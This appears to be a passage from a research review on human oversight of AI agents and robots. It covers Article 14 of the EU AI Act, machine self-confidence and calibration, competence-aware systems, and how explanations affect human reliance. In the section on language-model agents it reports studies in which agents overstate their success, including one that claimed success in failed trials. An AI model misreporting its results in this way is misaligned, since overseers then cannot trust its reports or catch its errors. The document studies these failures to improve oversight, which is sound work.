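The hotline results show that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, overgeneralizes when it interprets experiments by Green and Chen as proof that a person overseeing an AI is "cognitively incapable" of reliably correcting its errors. The hotline study examined past decisions and was not a controlled experiment, but these were real decisions by trained staff who had information the tool lacked or had miscalculated.

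Extra information can also mislead, as it seems to have done for the weaker bail judges. Supervisors also need to know what the agent has already taken into account. A planner who cuts a sales forecast because a promotion is ending will make the forecast less accurate if the software has already allowed for that.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's rules on human oversight cover only part of this list. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do certain things.

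| What a supervisor needs to know | Closest requirement in Article 14 |
|---|---|
| What the agent is about to do | People can monitor the system and correctly interpret its output |
| How likely it is to fail here | People can understand its relevant capacities and limitations |
| How well they would do instead | People remain aware that they may rely on the system too much |
| What is at stake | Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context |
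| How much time is left | Nothing on warning time, but people must be able to stop the system safely |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that supervisors be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Its biggest gap is in what supervisors must know about themselves, because awareness of over-reliance protects against missed interventions but not needless ones. It mentions a supervisor's own competence only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match, although Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people. Article 14 does not address how much time a supervisor has to intervene, but the ability to stop the system safely partly makes up for this, since a supervisor can act on weaker evidence if stopping does little harm.

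The word "limitations" could mean either a list of the situations where a system fails or just its average error rate. The supervisor of the two delivery robots would need the list. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises the related problem of setting clear standards for "effective" oversight.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and delayed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market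 before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The wording of Article 14 stayed the same, but its scope narrowed. The Commission can now limit how far it applies to products whose own safety laws give equal protection. Machinery, which includes many factory robots, has moved to a separate regime, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Cars were already under a similar arrangement. The European Union also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

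Official guidance so far covers which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission released draft guidelines on this for consultation on 19 May 2026 (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Under the draft, a company can't escape the high-risk category by putting a person in charge of the system, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (European Commission, 2026) are not binding and leave compliance to later guidelines. Technical standards will also address compliance (Data Protection Report, 2026, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*). Those guidelines and standards could settle whether a provider must describe a system's failures by kind of case or can give only an average.

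## Can a system report where it is competent?

Developers can describe a system's weak spots in advance, but the system could also estimate its own chance of success before each task. To be useful, this estimate must be specific to the task, match how often the system actually succeeds, and reach the supervisor in time to act on it.

In the earlier calculation, stepping in was worthwhile once the chance of failure passed about 11 percent. With that threshold, the supervisor should leave a robot alone if it reports a 95 percent chance of success and take over if it reports 80 percent, provided the figures are right. The reported chance also depends on how success is defined. A delivery robot that will probably arrive ten minutes late has a high chance of success only if that delay is acceptable.

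### Calibration and what an average can hide

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it completes 90 percent of the tasks it rates at 90 percent. Robot A from the previous section completes 900 of its 1,000 deliveries but fails on half of those over gravel. If it reports 90 percent confidence before every delivery, it is calibrated over the full set of deliveries but overconfident on gravel.

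| Surface | Deliveries | Reported confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 200 | 90% | 50% |
| Everything else | 800 | 90% | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

The robot is perfectly calibrated on average, because it is 40 points too confident on 200 deliveries and 10 points too cautious on the other 800. The supervisor in that example, who completes 80 percent of deliveries, would trust these reports and never take over, even on gravel.

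Real systems can be much more accurate on some inputs than on others. The image classifier used in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) was right 80 percent of the time overall, but 99 percent of the time on ships and 50 percent on airplanes.

A useful report must therefore also separate successes from failures. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Robot A scores 0.5 if it always reports 90 percent confidence, but 0.94 if it reports 50 percent on gravel and 100 percent elsewhere.

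The Brier score combines calibration and separation. It is the average squared gap between the reported probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Robot A's constant reports score 0.09, and the reports that distinguish gravel score 0.05. The Brier score doesn't measure how good the robot is at its job, since a robot that always fails and always reports a zero probability of success gets a perfect score of 0.

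Standard calibration methods replace each reported number with a corrected one, so they can't help robot A, which reports the same number for every surface. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich instead trained a second model on four features to correct a robot's first assessment. On a simulated navigation task and a robot-arm task, the second model was as well calibrated as the standard methods. It also separated successes from failures very well, even when the first assessment did much worse.

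### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

A system can be unfit for a task for several reasons, and a single confidence figure doesn't show which one applies. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides a system's self-assessment into five factors, in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Its main example is an autonomous vehicle that delivers doughnuts while a pursuer tries to catch it.

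| Factor | Question | What would lower the vehicle's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the system turn the user's wishes into the right goal? | Unclear instructions about which risks to avoid |
| Model and data validity | Does its model of the world match what it observes? | A pursuer that moves in unexpected ways |
| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough for this task? | Too little computing time for a large road network |
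| Expected outcome | Will its plan probably lead to an acceptable result? | A distant destination and a tight deadline |
| Past experience | How have it and similar systems done on similar tasks? | Earlier failures on the same roads |

Israelsen and colleagues worked out detailed methods only for solver quality and expected outcome. The factors also depend on each other. In one of their simulations, the expected-outcome score was as low as possible because the vehicle's planner had not finished working out a good plan. The score was correct, but a supervisor who saw only that score might have thought the roads were the problem.

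To calculate the expected-outcome score, the system simulates the task many times using its own policy and its own model of the world. It then compares each result with the worst result the user would accept. U is the average amount by which the runs beat this standard, and L is the average amount by which they fall short, with zeros for runs on the other side. In the simplest version, the score is

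(U − L) / (U + L)

which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a vehicle has a deadline and simulates ten trips. (These numbers are invented.)

| Simulated trips | U | L | Score | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 arrive 10 seconds early, 2 arrive 20 seconds late | 8 | 4 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 8 arrive 10 seconds early, 2 arrive 40 seconds late | 8 | 8 | 0 | 80% |
| All 10 arrive 1 second early | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

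The score reflects how bad the failures are, but it isn't a probability. The first two rows have the same chance of success and different scores, so a supervisor can't compare either score with an 11 percent threshold. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that counts the runs on each side of the standard and ignores the margins. It gives odds of 8 to 2 in both rows, which convert to the probability the supervisor needs, 80 percent. In the last row, the vehicle reports full confidence under both versions, even though a two-second delay would make every trip late.

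### The 2022 study of robot self-assessment

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether a robot's reports on its own proficiency help people decide when to take control. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid, most of which was hidden until the robot came near. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost 5 for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move.

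Each participant did some tasks without a confidence rating. Before the other tasks, the robot displayed one of five ratings, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. The rating came from 100 simulated runs for some participants and was random for others. The robot also drove well for some participants and picked half its moves at random for others.

Participants failed less often when they saw ratings based on simulations than when they saw none. They also aborted more tasks. Participants lost 3 points for aborting and 5 for failing, so aborting was sensible if the chance of failure was above 60 percent. But the statistical test covered successes, failures and aborts together, so it doesn't show whether people completed more tasks or mostly aborted more of the tasks they would have failed. The ratings appear to have come from simulations of good driving even when the robot then drove badly,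 which would have made some of them too optimistic.

The effect on trust was weaker. Participants rated the robot as slightly more capable and reliable when it gave informed ratings, but neither increase was statistically significant. The quality of the robot's driving had a large effect on both. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the trust questions based only on the driving.

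Participants drove more by hand when the rating was "bad" or "very bad", and tended to follow the ratings whether or not they were accurate. A supervisor who follows inaccurate ratings will fail to intervene when the robot is overconfident and will intervene needlessly when it is underconfident.

Israelsen and colleagues describe a similar study of approval rather than monitoring, in which 255 people approved or cancelled doughnut deliveries. Those who saw scores for both expected outcome and solver quality completed more deliveries than the other groups.

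### Reports that change during the task

A robot's rating of its own competence at the start of a task can quickly go out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), a robot compares its position with its predictions every second. It calculates the total probability of all positions less likely than the one it observed. If this total falls below a threshold, the robot counts the observation as a surprise, simulates the rest of the task again and updates its rating.

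The quick check took 0.003 seconds, while a new round of simulations took an average of 46 seconds. Raising the threshold made the robot reassess itself more often, which made its confidence more accurate but meant it spent more of the task computing. A 46-second delay may be acceptable for a robot that can stop and wait, but not for a car on a highway.

Conlon and colleagues demonstrated the method ten times with a real robot and a cardboard box. The robot started with high confidence, stopped when the box blocked its path, and reported "very bad confidence". After the supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control, the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. Conlon acted as the supervisor, so the demonstrations show that the method can work but not that it helps other people choose better moments to intervene.

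### Confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions

The robot was confident before it encountered the box because its simulations didn't include one. Running 10,000 simulations instead of ten would not have helped, since the path would have been clear in all of them. This kind of overconfidence is the most serious weakness of self-assessment, because a system often lacks the knowledge it needs to notice a gap in its model. Israelsen and colleagues compare it to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability.

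Detecting surprises helps only after something unexpected has happened. That was early enough for a robot that stopped in front of a box, but a robot near a hidden ledge might detect nothing unexpected until it fell. The robot must also be able to recognise what surprised it. Conlon and colleagues attached tags to the box so that the robot could identify it. Without the tags, the robot might have registered that it had stopped, simulated the same clear path and become confident again.

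A system could lower its confidence when it has little experience of similar tasks, which is one purpose of the past-experience factor. But it may misjudge which tasks are similar, as did the Volvo drivers who expected their car to avoid a garbage bag. Supervisors therefore need to know the conditions in which developers tested a system, and should give its confidence little weight in other conditions.

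### Competence-aware systems

A system can also learn from people's responses where it needs help. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that chooses both an action and a level of autonomy in each state.

| Level | What the person does | What the system can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action | Nothing |
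| Verified | Approves or refuses the action beforehand | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or no override |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | Nothing |

The system estimates how likely each response is and chooses the plan with the lowest expected penalty, including the burden on the person. Suppose asking for approval adds 2 points to the penalty, supervision adds 1, and each override adds 10 more. If the person overrides 5 percent of the time, supervision averages 1.5 points, which is less than the 2 points for asking. If they override 20 percent of the time, it averages 3 points, and the system should ask first.

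Basich and colleagues define the system's competence as the optimal level of autonomy it could choose if it knew exactly how likely the person was to give each response. Competence in this sense also depends on the supervisor, unlike in the sense used so far, so a capable robot with a nervous supervisor can have low competence.

The system has to try new levels of autonomy to find out whether they are more efficient, but trying them could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore use "gated exploration". The system starts with a list of the levels it may use for each action in each state, and must get a person's permission before trying one that isn't on the list. A delivery robot might start by asking before it opens any door, then later request permission to open some doors under supervision.

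In a campus simulation, such a robot asked for approval for 46 percent of its actions on the first trip. By trip 150 it asked for none, acted unsupervised 87.5 percent of the time and left the remaining actions to a person. It needed about 275 responses to learn this for one route. When the start and destination changed on each trip, it needed about 375 responses and 450 trips.

Basich and colleagues prove that the system will eventually use the cheapest level everywhere, under these assumptions:

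- The person nearly always responds in the same way to the same situation.
- The probabilities of the person's responses depend only on the current situation and don't change over time.
- The system keeps encountering every situation and trying every action, and its estimates of the person's responses settle down.
- The person is willing to permit every level on some path from the starting level to the cheapest one.

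The second assumption is doubtful for new supervisors, who are still learning what the system can do. Basich and colleagues reply that the system will still converge if people's responses eventually settle, and suggest a training period to speed this up.

### Learning from a mistaken supervisor

A supervisor's mistakes in the first few weeks do little lasting harm if the supervisor later stops making them. But the system learns to predict the supervisor's responses, whether or not they are right, so it will also learn any mistake the supervisor keeps making. If the supervisor always refuses to let a robot cross an easy road, the robot will learn to leave that crossing to a person, and the proof will still hold.

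Missed interventions are more dangerous. If a supervisor stops paying attention and never overrides the robot, the robot can't distinguish this from a careful supervisor who sees nothing wrong. It learns that overrides are rare and asks for permission to act unsupervised. The same inattentive supervisor decides whether to grant it, and may well agree. Checking a sample of the robot's actions against their results would help prevent this.

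Correct feedback can also look random to the system. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors but not pull them, and can't tell the two kinds apart. Its supervisor correctly approves some doors and refuses others, so the robot gets conflicting feedback about doors that look the same to it. In a follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), the system treats inconsistent feedback as a sign that its model is missing a feature. It then searches its other sensor data for a feature that would explain the responses, such as the size of the door. This improved performance in a simulated delivery task, but it can't work if the sensors don't record the missing feature. It also assumes that the supervisor is consistent, so a careless one might lead the system to look for a pattern that doesn't exist.

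### Requests for help and human interventions

An agent that can assess itself could ask for help when its confidence is low, so its supervisor would not have to watch constantly. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 tasks and would fail 100 of them. It asks for help before 80 of those failures and before 5 percent of the 9,900 tasks it would have completed.

| Would fail | Useful requests | Needless requests | Share that are useful | Failures without a request |
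|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 10,000 | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 8 | about 500 | under 2% | 2 |

If a supervisor takes a minute to look at each task, answering the 575 requests in the first row takes less than ten hours, while watching every task takes about 167 hours. But a supervisor who only answers requests will miss all 20 failures where the agent is confidently wrong and doesn't ask for help. A supervisor who watches every task could catch some of them, if they stay attentive.

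The second row shows that false alarms become a bigger problem as the agent improves, just as needless takeovers do. When fewer than 2 percent of requests are useful, the supervisor has to examine each case before taking over, and may stop doing so after a few hundred false alarms.

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) tested a robot that could ask for help and that people could interrupt. Participants supervised it in a simulation as it collected objects from grocery shelves.

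| What happens | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot collects the object alone | +3 |
| The robot asks for help and the person collects the object | +1 |
| The person interrupts and collects the object | 0 |
| The robot tries and fails | −4 |

The robot succeeded with 75 percent of the hard objects. Letting it try was therefore worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, slightly more than having it ask for help. But from data on 33 people, Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that participants let the robot attempt a hard object 94 percent of the time when their trust was high and 43 percent when it was low. This reduces the average value of an attempt to about 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust, so the robot should ask for help only when trust is low.

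A robot that followed this rule scored a median of 84 with 18 new participants, compared with 69 for a robot that never asked. The simulation decided at random whether each attempt would succeed, so people couldn't have known which ones would fail, and interrupting lost them points on average. The robot's requests therefore helped by preventing needless interventions, not by warning people of failures. The scoring also favoured requests, because the person did the same work after a request as after an interruption but earned a point only after a request.

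Warmsley and colleagues tested whether better self-assessment leads to better requests. Participants worked with two image classifiers that were each right 80 percent of the time. One used the probability it gave to its chosen label as its confidence. The other used a second network trained to predict whether the label was correct. Participants had five seconds to decide whether to label each image themselves, and their score counted both missed and needless interventions. With the second classifier, trust was about 40 percent higher and team performance about 5 percent higher, but each of the two rounds had only eight participants.

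In the first round, the classifier also asked for help less often after people ignored a request and more often after they stepped in without one. This adjustment could reduce false alarms, but it has the same weakness as a competence-aware system, because a supervisor who ignores good requests will receive fewer of them.

### How well do language-model agents predict their own success?

Agents built on language models can state their probability of success in words, without a simulator. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at separating the tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't. Given their inflated estimates, the models made roughly rational decisions about which tasks to attempt. Newer and larger models were generally no better at separating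 successes from failures, though Claude models did improve.

A supervisor could correct for constant overconfidence by, for example, subtracting 20 points from every report. But Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task with many steps, so a correction that was right at the start could be too small later.

Agents can misjudge their success even after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had completed its work gave itself a 77 percent chance of success, when the true rate was 22 percent. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work instead of just rating it tended to give the best calibration, but they remained overconfident. *From Language to Action* (2026) found similar errors when language models controlled a simulated robot. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success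 in every trial, including those it had failed. Claude made no false reports, but it never failed, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have noticed a failure.

Agents may be better at recognising hard tasks than at recognising when a particular attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small language models on simulated household tasks, before any training in self-assessment. Their confidence in the first few steps separated easier tasks from harder ones well (AUROC about 0.83). But across repeated attempts at the same task, their confidence before the first step did little or nothing to predict which attempts would succeed (AUROC 0.53 and 0.40).

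Across whole attempts at the same task, the agents' confidence scored 0.65, while a count of the steps taken so far scored 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other. For agents like these, a supervisor could learn more from the number of steps taken than from asking the agent how confident it is.

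## Do explanations of single decisions help people catch errors?

A supervisor can see from a low confidence rating that something may be wrong, but not what. A local explanation gives reasons for one output rather than for a system's overall behaviour. For example, a program that labels a film review as positive might highlight the words that counted most towards that label. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies three kinds of local explanation: highlighted parts of the input, reasons in ordinary language, and the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer.

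Explanations are meant to help people notice bad reasons and override the decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this has a good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But this works only if wrong answers tend to come with visibly bad reasons. Sun warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer.

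### Why early results looked promising

Several early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) re-examined these experiments and found that the AI alone would have done even better.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
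| Predicting people's income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When an AI is much more accurate than a person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will raise the person's score. Suppose an AI is right on 87 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and explanations make a person 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. On average, the person gains 8.7 correct answers and loses 1.3, without getting any better at spotting errors. If the AI were right only half the time, the same change would not raise the person's score.

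Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. This gave each more chance to correct the other's mistakes, and people who accepted every AI answer couldn't score much higher than they did unaided.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

The researchers recruited 1,626 people online. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, and others answered 20 reasoning questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. As in the assembly-line experiment, an AI called Marvin recommended an answer each time. It was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87 percent on beer reviews, 85 percent on book reviews and 67 percent on the LSAT questions.

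About 100 people completed each version of each task:

- One group worked without Marvin.
- One group saw Marvin's recommendation and its confidence.
- One group also saw an explanation of the recommended answer.
- One group saw explanations of Marvin's top two answers.
- "Adaptive" groups saw an explanation of the second answer only when Marvin's confidence was low.

For the reviews, software highlighted influential words, except in one adaptive version, where a researcher picked the phrases. For the LSAT questions, a researcher wrote short arguments based on a preparation book. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. They earned a bonus for scoring above 90 percent on the reviews, a score they couldn't reach by always following Marvin.

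On beer reviews, people scored 82 percent alone, 89 percent with Marvin's recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. People working with Marvin scored higher than either did alone on all three tasks, so the experiment produced complementarity. But no type of explanation did significantly better than showing only the recommendation and confidence.

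This average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when Marvin was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A beer review could only be positive or negative, so people must have accepted both right and wrong recommendations more often. Marvin was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel out a loss of about five points on the other eight. A supervisor who responded the same way would make fewer needless interventions but miss more necessary ones.

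Book reviews were an exception, as the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5 percent when Marvin was wrong. Most people working alone got these reviews right, so participants may have seen Marvin make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

Adaptive explanations made people agree less with low-confidence recommendations but didn't significantly improve their scores. People who rejected a recommendation still had to work out the right answer. Marvin's confidence alone also showed people roughly where to look for mistakes, since seven of the eight in each set of reviews were in the half where it was least confident.

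### Persuasion, overload and the effort of checking

One possible reason for these results is that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model. Explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67 to 78 percent, and with wrong answers from 78 to 83 percent. Agreement with wrong answers was higher because the study used questions that most people get wrong. When the answer was wrong, explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 percent. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that people checking facts relied too much on a language model when its explanation was wrong.

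People do pay some attention to an explanation's content, though. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in the study by Kim and colleagues contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 percent when it was consistent.

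Explanations may also overload people with information. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who could see how a model estimated apartment prices were less likely to correct its large mistakes. Those who saw the most information made the worst predictions, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overload doesn't explain the results with Marvin very well. In a pilot study, highlighting evidence for both answers did less harm when Marvin was wrong than highlighting evidence for only one, even though it gave people more to look at.

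Fok and Weld think the main problem is that most explanations don't make an answer easier to check. They describe a film review that praises the special effects and story, then ends by calling the film terrible. A program wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so a person can find the mistake only by reading the rest of the review, which is what they would have had to do without the program.

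### Checking a path through a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right about 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could spot the mistake.

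The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong answers.

| What people saw | Effect on accepting wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Highlighted path, small maze (10 × 10) | No clear change from the recommendation alone |
| Highlighted path, medium maze (25 × 25) | No clear change |
| Highlighted path, large maze (50 × 50) | Less often |
| Written directions ("left, up, right..."), all sizes | No clear change |
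| Path that turned blue after crossing a wall, large maze | Never |

These results fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking. A highlighted path saves little work in a small maze, which is easy to solve without help, but saves a lot in a large one. Written directions are nearly useless because following them on the maze is also hard. The researchers had expected highlighted paths to help in medium mazes too, and suggest those mazes weren't difficult enough. The result for blue paths comes from only 15 people.

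Simple persuasion explains the results less well, because if it were at work, written directions should have made people accept more wrong answers. Overload could explain why the directions failed, but not why highlighted paths helped only in large mazes.

People also checked more when they had more to gain. They accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five, checking and correcting its answers earns an average of 10 cents extra per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Few people would search a large maze for a fifth of a cent. Accepting an answer without checking it can therefore be sensible, as can checking a reliable agent less often.

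The mazes were a favourable test of explanations because every wrong answer came with an explanation that exposed the mistake. Finding the mistake didn't reveal the right exit, so people still had to solve the maze.

### Sources and other evidence people can check

Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier studies of AI advice. In their view, the explanations made answers checkable in only five, including mazes and trivia questions, and in all five people with the AI did better than either alone. They found no such advantage in 21 of the others. The remaining three, which include Bansal and colleagues' reviews and LSAT questions, did show it, but people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations made answers checkable. The maze experiments are better evidence because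 the researchers deliberately varied how much effort checking took.

Sources also make an answer easier to check. In the study by Kim and colleagues, adding links to sources without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 68 percent and raised agreement with correct ones from 67 to 73 percent. With both sources and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 77 percent.

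Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so this difference may be partly because those who clicked were more careful. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of sources that language models provide.

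Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a similar trade-off in fact-checking. People consistently used the underlying evidence to check an AI's claims, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is sensible if people can recognise a flawed explanation, but they may miss errors when a flawed explanation is convincing.

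### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also make people think about a problem before accepting the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer.

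| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Immediate explanation | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first helped them catch errors, but it didn't significantly improve their overall results. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that people in the thinking-first groups did about five points worse when it was right, probably because they rejected some good suggestions. Making people think first could still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction. But when the AI was wrong, even these groups did far worse than people who never saw its suggestion.

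Another approach is to give people arguments both for and against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a language model's answers to hard science and maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had studied these subjects at school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
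|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers equally often with the full reasoning and with no explanation, but accepted more correct answers with the full reasoning. The full reasoning therefore helped them tell right answers from wrong ones as well as arguments on both sides did. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people do this, and that reasoning traces increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided arguments, but each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong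 answers each, and a difference of seven points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

Reading a model's reasoning also doesn't help people much in noticing what it leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in AI reasoning about moral scenarios. People caught contradictions and invented details at moderate to high rates, but noticed omissions only 40 percent of the time. Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning that real models produced. The film review explanation had a similar problem, since every highlighted word was accurate but the important ones were missing.

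### Explanations during driving

Even a good local explanation takes time to read. Participants in the study by Bansal and colleagues spent around 17 seconds on each review and a minute on each LSAT question. A car travelling at 70 km/h covers about 330 metres in 17 seconds. The drivers on the Volvo test track had about three seconds once the obstacle came into view. Reading even a short message might take two seconds, which would use up most of that time and take the driver's eyes off the road. The driver would not have time to think for 30 seconds first, as participants did in the meal experiment.

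A car also makes decisions continuously, so a driver can't read an explanation for each one. Explanations that appear only when the car detects a problem would miss its confident mistakes, as requests for help do. A symbol showing which objects the car has detected might still have helped the Volvo drivers who saw the garbage bag and expected the car to avoid it. But they would have needed to notice the missing symbol and understand what it meant within those three seconds.

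Robots that can stop and wait give their supervisors more time. A person could read why a delivery robot has stopped at a door before deciding whether to steer it through. This is harder with several robots. The search-and-rescue operators were already slower to look at new detections when they were supervising, and a written explanation for each detection would have given them more to read. Supervisors of fast-moving systems have less time to read explanations, so they need to learn about the system's weaknesses mostly before it starts moving.

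## Does watching selected examples of behaviour show people when to take control?

One way to prepare supervisors is to show them a policy summary, a small set of recordings of an agent's behaviour. For a self-driving car, these might be clips of it overtaking a lorry, joining a highway and braking for a pedestrian. From the clips, the supervisor forms a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the agent behaves and where it fails, and later uses this model to decide when to take over.

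### Why the choice of clips matters

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that a recording of a self-driving car might show an hour of traffic jam, and that viewers may stop paying attention before anything important happens. They wrote a program that looks for moments when an agent's choice makes a big difference. In each state, it subtracts the value of the worst action from the value of the best, where an action's value is the total reward the agent expects after taking it. The program keeps the five states with the largest differences and shows a short clip around each.

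Amir and Amir tested this with three agents that played the video game Ms. Pacman at different skill levels. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose which one should play for them, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. Their odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times higher with the program's clips than with random ones, and 12 times higher than with clips from the start of the agent's play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. A driver could likewise misjudge an autonomous car from its first few minutes on the road.

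The most important moments can also be nearly identical, so five clips might all show the same narrow escape. A second version of the program avoided this by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. In an experiment with 48 people, the second version helped participants tell apart the two agents closest in skill.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they chose. In one comparison in the first experiment, they chose better with the program's clips than with random ones but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out. Choosing the better of two agents is also easier than knowing when to take over from one, because a viewer can choose from a general impression of skill.

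### Two definitions of a critical state

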